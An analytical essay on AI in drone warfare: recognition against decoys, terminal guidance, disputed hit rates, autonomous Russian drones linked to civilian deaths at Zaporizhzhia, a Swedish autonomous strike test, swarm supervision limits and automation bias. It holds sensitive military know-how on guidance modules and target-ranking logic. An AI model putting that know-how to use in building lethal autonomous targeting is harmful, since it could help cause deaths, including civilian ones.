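Camouflage hides the cues that a network uses to recognise a vehicle. A net breaks up the vehicle's outline, and branches cover its texture. A decoy supplies the same cues without the vehicle. A network that labels an inflatable tank "tank" is working as its engineers trained it, because they used pictures that show only what tanks look like. Other evidence, such as heat, can help. The thermal camera on the X10D drone, made by the American company Skydio, lets an operator judge whether a vehicle has been running recently or stands abandoned.

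CSIS credits recognition software with countering decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main problems that confound both software and operators. Both claims may be true at different times. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software on new pictures, so it may catch one kind of decoy until the enemy builds a better one. Error rates against new decoys would be more informative than either claim, though manufacturers have little reason to publish high error rates.

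Recognition is less reliable in unfamiliar scenes because a model learns from whatever distinguished the marked objects in its training pictures, including the background. If most of the tanks in those pictures stood on summer mud, snow changes much of what the model learned to respond to. A soldier who has never seen a tank in snow would still recognise one. Scaleout says its models lose accuracy over time when exposed to Arctic conditions, camouflage or new types of target.

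The usual remedy is to retrain the network on local pictures. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) reports that engineers can adapt a Scaleout model trained in a desert to a city within a day. Even if a day is enough, a drone has to collect the new pictures first, and somebody has to notice which labels are wrong. An attack drone that explodes on the wrong object may send back no data for retraining.

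A tracker can fail even after locking on to a target. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites this as one of several reported glitches in the Lancet's automatic mode. The footage doesn't show whether smoke, a poor match or something else caused the swerve.

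### Terminal guidance

In terminal guidance, the pilot finds, classifies and chooses the target, and the machine follows it and flies the last stretch. This division uses the pilot's understanding of context and the software's speed.

Manufacturers told CSIS that a system called VGI-9 was among the most widely used. The pilot flies the drone to the area. If the display shows heavy jamming on the way, he can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through. He then studies an enlarged section of the picture. Once he has confirmed a target, he activates the lock, and the software flies the final descent. He can still make small corrections with the stick if the link works.

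A rival module from a company called The Fourth Law costs roughly $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the view changes.

The benefit is clearest against moving vehicles. CSIS reports a delay of two to three seconds for FPV pilots, in which time a truck at 60 kilometres per hour covers 33 to 50 metres. Terminal guidance also takes much less skill to use, and CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

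Precision is still limited. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest part. The pilot also chooses the target from hundreds of metres away. If a civilian car pulls up beside the truck after he has locked on, only he can recognise that the situation has changed, but if the link has gone, he is out of the loop and can't intervene.

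Terminal guidance can also serve as lost-link behaviour. In Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's covert drone attack deep inside Russia on June 1, 2025, software could guide drones to their targets if they lost contact with the operator, according to Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025). The outlet relied on CSIS, which judged only that AI had probably been critical in training this software.

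These systems were rare at first. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built that year. By August 2026, locking on to a target that an operator had chosen was the only use of machine vision to have reached a large scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

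### How often the drones hit

The most striking figures for terminal guidance come from CSIS's interviews in Ukraine, with people who differ in what they know and what they have to gain.

| Claim | Source | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 per cent of FPV missions succeed, or 30 to 50 per cent with highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, through CSIS | They fly the drones and have no module to sell, but may be estimating from memory |
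| Autonomous navigation raises success from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent | CSIS, from interviews with officials, operators and manufacturers | Manufacturers profit from high figures, and CSIS has since urged the US military to adopt more autonomy |
| Machine vision is "raw" and works "mediocrely" on front-line drones | A Ukrainian manufacturer, through the Institute for the Study of War | He had tested it for almost two years, and may compete with firms that sell it |

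CSIS also reports that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree with the hit rates. If each drone has an independent chance p of hitting, a hit takes 1/p drones on average, or 6.7 at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But both claims may have come from the same people, in which case their agreement adds little evidence for either.

The success rate depends on whether attempts are counted from launch or from lock-on. If crews launch 100 drones, lose 40 before their pilots can lock on to anything, and hit with 45 of the other 60, the rate is 75 per cent per lock-on but 45 per cent per launch. The manufacturer who called the technology raw described such losses before lock-on. He said Ukrainian crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target, while guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that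 flew longer distances. He also reported trouble with moving targets, whereas CSIS describes VGI-9 as able to strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres per hour.

The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. An average pilot whose hit rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent improves fivefold, but an expert who already hits 40 per cent of the time would not quite double his rate. CSIS's summary of "three to four times" is accurate only if the unguided rate is near the top of its range.

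Terminal guidance very probably increases the number of hits, because it removes the delay and the broken link when they do the most harm. The size of the gain is much less certain. A commander deciding how many drones to send should not plan on a hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent unless his own crews have recorded that rate across all their launches.

### V2U and the attack on Zaporizhzhia

A drone that chooses its own target takes over a task that terminal guidance leaves to the pilot. In July 2026 CSIS wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself. It added that Russia had come closest, with its "fully autonomous" V2U drone. Later in the same paper, it wrote that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These statements contradict each other unless "end-to-end" is a higher standard than "fully autonomous". CSIS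 also makes the later statement while urging the American military to start experimenting, and a Russian lead strengthens that argument.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War gave the most detailed early account of an unnamed Russian drone that is very probably the V2U. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed six of them flying as a group on May 18, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Each carried a three-kilogram warhead, a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. The drone reportedly navigated by the terrain, then detected, classified and selected a target without requiring an operator to approve the strike.

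Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six, which is a lot for a trial but a small share of the thousands of drones the two armies launch daily. The drone's parts are consistent with the claim that it selects targets, but the Jetson computer among them can also run terminal guidance or navigation. It is unknown how often the software chose correctly.

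Stronger evidence came from a different Russian drone, the cheap fixed-wing Molniya. On July 6, 2026, a Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of experimental targeting system.

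Ukrainian investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank. According to Meduza, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. Investigators also found Jetson computers inside. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and target-recognition code. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports this.

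The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drone or approved its final dive. They don't prove that software chose the target, because a drone without a link could also fly to fixed coordinates. The code is better evidence of that, but the public has only the Ukrainian officials' account of it. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

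An AI-guided Russian drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, killing three civilians at a petrol station, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The recognition software may have worked and the steering failed, or the other way round.

Ukraine has been moving in the same direction. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced a "mothership" drone that could find and strike targets by itself with two smaller drones, though the Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), based on a June interview with the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, reported that Ukraine kept a human in the loop for combat decisions. In July, however, Fedorov said that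 Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that selected targets independently. Ukraine can keep human approval as a principle while running a trial without it, but the principle no longer describes everything its forces do.

Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that people still choose most targets. In late September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine had both deployed semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought it plausible that they would within a few years. In November, Poda (2026) reported in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* that AI had helped Russian drones pick their own targets. Russian pilots were also steering Molniya drones by cable that month, so the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia doesn't show whether a pilot or AI chose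 its target.

The evidence supports a position between CSIS's two statements. If the Ukrainian findings are right, Russia has used drones in combat that choose the final target, which meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. But people chose the petrol station and the kinds of object that the software would recognise. No one has shown regular use of full autonomy as CSIS describes it, in which a person gives the drone a goal and it works out everything else.

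### The Swedish test

A Swedish demonstration shows more clearly how a machine chooses a target, because the developer has explained how its software works. The test took place in January at a range in Karlskoga and attracted wide attention in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a small drone from BAE Systems' ALMA project, running Scaleout's software, flew over the snow, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

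The drone chooses a target by ranking the objects it has recognised. Scaleout describes a weighted formula that scores every detected object, and the steering software receives the one with the highest score. Suppose the formula multiplies an object's military value by its recognition score. A radar vehicle with a value of 10 and a recognition score of 0.6 gets 6 points, and a truck with a value of 3 and a recognition score of 0.95 gets 2.85. The drone attacks the radar vehicle, although that vehicle is much more likely than the truck to have been misidentified. Somebody chose the military values before take-off, so part of the decision was still human, but nobody compared these two vehicles.

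Articles about the test disagreed on how much people had contributed. In *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, Downing (2026) wrote that the drones required "no human input" and no outside communications. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) stressed that the drone had relied on a map drawn by a person. People also set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it, and the software chose the target within those limits. A pilot was on the loop with a working link throughout, but never had to step in.

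The demonstration showed that a cheap drone can perform all four functions with its own computer. It didn't test what happens when nobody can intervene, and one successful strike is little evidence of the error rate. Weapons could choose targets without a person before they used image recognition. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose locations nobody knew at launch. The Harpy searches for radar signals, and very few civilian objects on a battlefield emit similar ones, while a camera drone has to tell one vehicle from another.

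| Function | Terminal guidance | Molniya, as Ukrainian investigators describe it | Swedish test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Classifying | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Choosing | Pilot | Software, at a place the operator set | Software, within limits people set |
| Following | Software | Software | Software |
| Chance to stop the attack | Only while the link works | None after launch | Pilot on standby |

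### Why a boundary matters

Limiting where a drone may look keeps it away from friendly troops. It also makes the drone's recognition software more trustworthy, because the share of flagged objects that are real targets depends on what else is in the area.

Suppose a drone searches a wide area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its software finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990 objects. That gives nine correct flags and about 20 false ones. If the drone attacked everything it flagged, more than two-thirds of its attacks would hit the wrong object.

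Now suppose that a person who knows the ground draws a boundary around the same 10 targets, with only 10 other objects inside.

| | Wide area | Inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10 | 10 |
| Other objects | 990 | 10 |
| Targets flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Other objects flagged | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 98% |

The software is the same in both columns. To do as well without the boundary, its engineers would have to reduce the rate of false flags from one in 50 to about one in 5,000. Drawing the boundary on a map is far easier if someone knows where the targets are likely to be. That knowledge usually comes from reconnaissance crews like the two soldiers.

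A boundary can also mislead, as the example shows. The 2 per cent rate might hold for farm vehicles but not for decoys, which the enemy puts where real targets would be. If the 10 other objects are decoys that fool the software half the time, it flags five of them, and the share of correct flags falls to 64 per cent. Vehicles also move, so a boundary that enclosed no civilian traffic at dawn may contain a dozen cars by eight o'clock. A time limit on the delegation helps with this, as it did for the autopilot's strip along the road.

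A boundary makes the drone more likely to attack the right kind of object, but it doesn't protect people nearby. The Molniya's operator had apparently narrowed its search to a single petrol station, where it was likely to find propane tanks but where people also stop for fuel.

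## One person supervising many machines

Uncrewed aircraft still need many people. In 2012 the Defense Science Board reported that one Predator patrol required 170 people, and in July 2026 CSIS counted three to six for one small attack drone in Ukraine. An army that wants to field hundreds of robots at once will run out of people unless each person can supervise several machines.

### Why uncrewed aircraft need so many people

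A Predator patrol runs for 24 hours, so every post needs at least three people on eight-hour shifts, and more to cover days off. Many of these people never touch the aircraft's controls. The Board found that about a third of the staff behind Air Force drones processed sensor data, and that each patrol needed 19 analysts. If 19 is the number at work at one time, three shifts come to 57, which is a third of 170. New cameras that film a whole town at once could raise the requirement to as many as 2,000 analysts per patrol.

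The Board attributed some of the remaining demand for people to the rush to war. Engineers had built these aircraft as remotely operated prototypes, with little thought to which functions a computer might take over, so commanders assigned people to do the work that had not been automated. The Air Force declared that staffing its uncrewed aircraft was its most critical personnel problem.

CSIS lists the crew for a drone strike in Ukraine as a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. This list covers only the crew for one strike, while the Predator figure covers everyone behind a day-long patrol, so comparing them doesn't show that small drones are 30 times as efficient. In both cases, most of the people would still be needed if software did only the flying.

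### The fan-out formula

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively, from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring its performance back to that level.

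FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's time. The formula gives 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the pilot has just enough time to deal with the other four.

This schedule keeps him busy every second and works only if the drones need him in strict rotation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. They added waiting time (WT), during which a drone needs help but isn't getting any:

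FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the same pilot can handle 120/60 + 1 = 3 drones.

Thirty seconds is a realistic figure. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions) and that the pilot helps the drones in the order in which they need him. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

| Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait for his attention |
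|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 s |
| 4 | 69% | 24 s |
| 5 | 80% | 37 s |
| 8 | 97% | 98 s |

Waiting time grows with the number of drones, so a designer can't use waiting times measured with three drones to predict performance with eight.

The table also assumes that the pilot notices at once when a drone needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew planned routes, but unexpected events forced participants to replan seven or 13 times in half an hour. Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the participant hadn't noticed the problem averaged 264 seconds.

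Including the waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on which version of the software participants used. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but a staffing plan based on the original formula is still hard to defend.

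Even the corrected formula seems to give too high a number. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested a new model against the two most common older ones and found that both older models overestimated what people achieved. It attributes the error to neglect time, which mixes how long a robot can work alone with how long its supervisor thinks it can. Suppose a drone can work alone for 120 seconds. By the original formula, a nervous pilot who checks each drone every 60 seconds can handle only three. One who leaves each drone for 240 seconds appears to manage nine, but each drone then goes two minutes at a time without the help it needs. Better training could therefore raise fan-out without any change to the drone.

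### Limits in simulators

Chen and colleagues reviewed experiments with very different tasks and limits:

| Simulated task | Result |
|---|---|
| Redirecting missiles in flight while answering messages | Performance fell above 16 missiles |
| Approving weapon release against targets found by drones | A model predicted overload at 13 drones, with no other task |
| Searching for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots, including steering and camera work | People found the most victims with 8 |
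| Searching for targets with highly autonomous robots | Fan-out of up to 9 in open surroundings and 5 in cluttered ones |
| Selecting targets for 4, 6 or 8 drones | A secondary monitoring task suffered at 8 |
| Inspecting sites with 2, 4 or 8 ground robots | 4 robots completed more inspections than 2, but 8 brought no further gain |

The number of machines one person can supervise is highest for missiles, probably because they fly themselves and need only an occasional decision. In the target-selection experiment, perceived workload depended more on the number of targets than on the number of drones. This suggests that planners should consider decisions per minute before the number of vehicles. The predicted overload at 13 drones is a problem for any force that wants a person to approve every attack, because delegating the flying does not reduce the number of approvals.

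In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to set one manageable size for all swarms, and study what happens when the size changes. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one that vanished. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. A supervisor may therefore struggle when a colleague suddenly hands over eight drones, even if he could have managed the same total had it built up gradually. However, the participants only watched the drones, and software could report a missing one automatically.

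### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger groups outdoors. In November 2021, at an army training site in Fort Campbell, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and wheeled robots through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. A program used data from sensors on the commander's body to estimate workload every five seconds, and only 3.2 per cent of its 12,181 estimates indicated overload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system in the same trial, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

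The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 real ones. The two people who took turns as commander had helped develop the system. Other team members changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander which plans to launch. Printed markers represented enemies, civilians and bombs, so the robots didn't have to tell a truck from a tank.

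The overload figure is also uncertain. The researchers expected vision to be one of the main burdens, but an eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so they estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. The trial is good evidence that an expert with a support crew can direct about 100 robots, but it provides little evidence of how many soldiers an army would save.

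Smaller demonstrations also involve helpers who are easy to overlook. MITRE's *Intuitive Control of Robotic Systems Could Revolutionize Combat* describes one developer who directed three air and ground robots from her home using a tablet. People at the test site told her which commands to give and how the robots were behaving, while safety operators stood by.

At Fort Campbell, the commander could manage so many robots because he rarely chose them individually. He could order a survey of a building, and software would pick nearby drones with suitable cameras. If a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. Both commanders reported that their workload rose when they had to select vehicles by hand. One said that without automatic assignment they were "stuck in the mud" and couldn't attend to anything else.

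### Letting software assign the work

Suppose the two soldiers now have two drones, A and B, and want pictures of a bridge and a wood. The flight times are:

| | To the bridge | To the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Drone B | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

Sending drone A to the wood and drone B to the bridge takes a total of 11 minutes' flying. Sending A to the bridge, because it is the nearest drone, raises the total to 16, since B then needs 12 minutes to reach the wood. A person can work this out for two drones, but there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten drones with ten places. Planning software can find the best pairing quickly.

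With the shorter plan, the first picture of the bridge arrives two minutes later, so the 16-minute plan is better if the commander expects tanks to cross at any moment. Software can minimise flight time, but someone has to decide whether that is the right goal.

A central computer can assign tasks to the drones, or the drones can hold an auction in which each bids according to its position and availability. Auctions don't depend on a single computer, but the Board warned that they require a lot of radio traffic, a drawback under jamming. Drones can coordinate with little or no communication if each follows simple rules, as ants do. In 2012 the Board knew of no tool that could predict whether such rules would produce the intended group behaviour, or what would happen if the surroundings changed radically.

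*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes an intermediate approach that its developers brought to an earlier OFFSET trial. The operator marks areas on a tablet without having to direct individual drones. Each drone keeps adjusting its path so that the group divides its time among the areas according to the priorities the operator marked.

Software also has to keep the vehicles apart. One method is to give them separate heights or areas, and the plans at Fort Campbell launched the first surveys region by region to reduce the risk of collisions. Replanning is harder to supervise, because a change for one drone can alter the routes of several others. Chen and colleagues report that operators in a US Navy programme questioned automated plans and had trouble understanding the reasons for them. The operators also struggled to state their goals in the form the software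 required. Time spent checking a plan counts as interaction time in the fan-out formula.

### What Delta automates

According to CSIS, Ukraine's coordination software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew one application at a time as units asked for more. Ukraine now fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. The table combines CSIS's account of Delta with the crews' descriptions of their work.

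| Work | Delta's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Building a picture of the battlefield | Combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, allies and civilians' chatbot messages | Fly the reconnaissance drones and enter targets they find |
| Keeping drones apart | Coordinates flights and helps to identify friendly drones | Steer each drone |
| Watching video | Streams it live and analyses it with AI | Judge what an object means |
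| Attacking | Shares target positions and carries messages | Choose the target and carry out the strike |

Delta has mainly automated information sharing. A strike crew no longer needs a chain of radio calls to learn what a reconnaissance crew has found. But CSIS still reports one pilot per drone, so Delta has done little to increase fan-out in the strict sense. It probably saves more work for the staff who would otherwise reconcile maps and warn units about one another's flights.

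CSIS expects such software to select targets and weapons eventually, and wants the Pentagon to count it as a weapon system if it can do so without a person. None of the functions CSIS lists for Delta today go that far. But the software could end up selecting targets in practice without any formal decision, for example if crews began to attack whatever the video analysis flagged.

### Orders in ordinary language

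In 2012 the Board knew of no unmanned vehicle that took orders in ordinary language. Language models have since made this fairly easy to build. In 2025 the planner for robots that dismantle car batteries accepted new objectives in plain sentences, and several teams applied the idea to drones in 2026.

A language model can write a program for the drones to run. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) trained a small model on pairs of commands and drone code, so that a user could type an order and get a working program. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli (2026) instead had the model issue further commands during the flight as the mission developed, using current data it received through a standard description of each drone. Tests with six models on four swarm missions showed both promise and limits, and Iannoli concluded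 that a language model needs this supporting structure to control a swarm dependably.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026) reports the clearest success rate. Its system turned one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones and located the incident in 95.7 per cent of 255 simulated missions, failing in 11. Its developers next plan to fly physical drones and to compare written orders with manual route planning on planning time, workload and how well people detect errors.

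Error detection matters because, as with the battery planner, the pilot has to check how the software interpreted his sentence. If he types "stay away from the village", the model has to choose the distance. Suppose typing takes 20 seconds and checking the routes takes 60. For one drone, marking points on the map might have been quicker. If checking ten routes takes no longer than checking one, the same 80 seconds covers ten drones, or eight seconds each.

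### Losing sight of the single machine

Commanding machines as a group saves the operator's attention by hiding detail about each one. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found across three experiments that group commands are necessary for large teams but make it harder to see what an individual machine is doing and to redirect it. For example, a map that shows ten drones as one coloured patch is easy to read, but the operator may not see that one of them is icing up. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

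At Fort Campbell, the assignment software treated real and simulated drones alike, which could have injured someone. During one shift, a commander was supposed to launch only simulated drones because safety staff were near the real ones. He couldn't rely on the software to pick only simulated drones, so he selected them one by one, knowing that a mistake might start a real one beside a colleague. Adams and colleagues also report that position data sometimes arrived at least half a minute late, long enough for a drone moving at ten metres per second to travel 300 metres. The commanders, one of whom described it as "flying blind", kept giving orders anyway.

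A wrong order to a group also reaches every member. Suppose people enter a fatally wrong height once in every 100 orders. If ten pilots control one drone each, they lose an average of one drone in every ten launches of the whole group, and rarely more than one at a time. If one pilot gives a single order to all ten, the average loss is the same, but the pilot loses all ten drones together, in about one launch out of 100. A correction may reach only some of the drones if the radio link is patchy.

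Launching in stages limits the damage from a mistake. If the pilot sends the ten drones up in pairs and watches each pair for 30 seconds, he will lose only two drones to a wrong height, but the launch will take two and a half minutes of his full attention.

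## The operator's attention and judgement after the handover

A pilot who launches ten drones in pairs relies on himself to notice if a pair flies too low. Most plans for delegation likewise have a person watch the machine and intervene when it goes wrong. Watching is a different task from flying, and experiments and accidents suggest that people are worse at watching than designers expect.

### From doing to watching

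Suppose the two soldiers' drone now flies itself and labels the vehicles in its picture. When the pilot flew it by hand, he corrected the height every few seconds, and he learned something from each correction about the wind and the state of the wings. Now he looks at readings that are almost always normal.

Noticing rare events over a long period takes vigilance, which people lose quickly. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it took a double step. After the first half-hour, they missed noticeably more double steps. Chen and colleagues point out that supervising a machine that makes every decision is the same kind of job and can make the supervisor complacent.

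The pilot also loses situation awareness, his mental picture of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. If he keeps having to add power by hand, he suspects ice and realises that he may not get home. An autopilot that adds the power hides that clue. His attention is also elsewhere, because the soldiers delegated the flying so that he could study the camera picture. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers using automation had worse situation awareness than in manual driving when they turned to other tasks.

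Skill fades more slowly. If the aircraft normally lands itself, the pilot lands it by hand only when something has broken, which is when landing is hardest. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and others in which software diagnosed faults while participants also answered messages. The software improved performance on both tasks, but participants who had used the most automated version did worse when they had to work by hand again. This happened within a single experiment, so it provides little evidence of what a pilot forgets over a year.

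### When the automation fails

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is the main attempt to measure these drawbacks. Each of its 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if the machine did more at one stage of the work or took over a later stage, such as deciding.

The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the designs within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to +1.

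| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures describe how consistent the effects were, not how large, so a correlation of −0.34 could stand for a slightly slower reaction or for a crash. The averages also hide differences between experiments. After a breakdown, people did worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, about the same in three and better in one. In two experiments, more automation raised the workload instead of lowering it. The evidence on situation awareness is partly indirect, because the meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness.

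The damage was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two experiments supplied that figure. A plausible explanation is that a camera operator who must decide whether to report a labelled truck has to know what is going on around it, while one who only confirms the software's recommendation does not.

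The objection that most participants were students still applies. In a later reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that such experiments could predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and preferred to draw design principles from studying those systems directly. The meta-analysis gives good reason to test how a drone crew copes with a breakdown, but it can't reliably predict how badly the crew would perform.

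### Too much trust and too little

Software can also mislead its operator when it is working but gives a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the software's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, such as reporting a tractor as a tank because the software labelled it "tank", and errors of omission, such as missing a tank because no label appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

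How much trust is justified depends on how often each side is right. Suppose the camera operator tells military trucks from civilian ones correctly 80 per cent of the time, the software manages 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 trucks:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 72 | 8 |
| Operator wrong | 18 | 2 |

The operator and the software disagree about 26 trucks, and the software is right about 18 of them. An operator who always defers to the software will be right 90 times instead of 80, but will make eight mistakes he would have avoided alone. Anyone who investigated only those eight mistakes would call his deference automation bias.

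A better policy is to take a second look whenever the operator and the machine disagree. If the second look settles 95 per cent of the disagreements correctly, the pair is right about 97 times out of 100. But the operator has to make up his own mind before he sees the machine's label. Otherwise he may agree with it, and then nothing prompts the second look.

In Manzey's experiment, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still reduce the number of software errors that operators miss. If the software's errors fall from ten in 100 to one, while the share that operators catch falls from a half to a fifth, the number they miss drops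 from 5 to 0.8.

The largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants read that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. The advice was right in a random half of cases.

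Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For advice from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of a little knowledge making people overconfident. People who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

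Half the advice was good, so a changed answer could be a correction rather than a sign of bias. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at telling good advice from bad. In this group, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with background in AI from about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, to nearly 70. But no army would knowingly field software that is wrong half the time, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave after a thousand correct labels.

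### Experiments with soldiers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the predicted chance of following it was 8 per cent for a cadet and 18 per cent for a member of the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

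It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the public and were better at the task before any advice, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for both factors, but the surveys were three years apart and the cadets were not randomly assigned to military training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The published total is 516, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. Cadets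 may therefore be less averse to algorithms than the figure suggests.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

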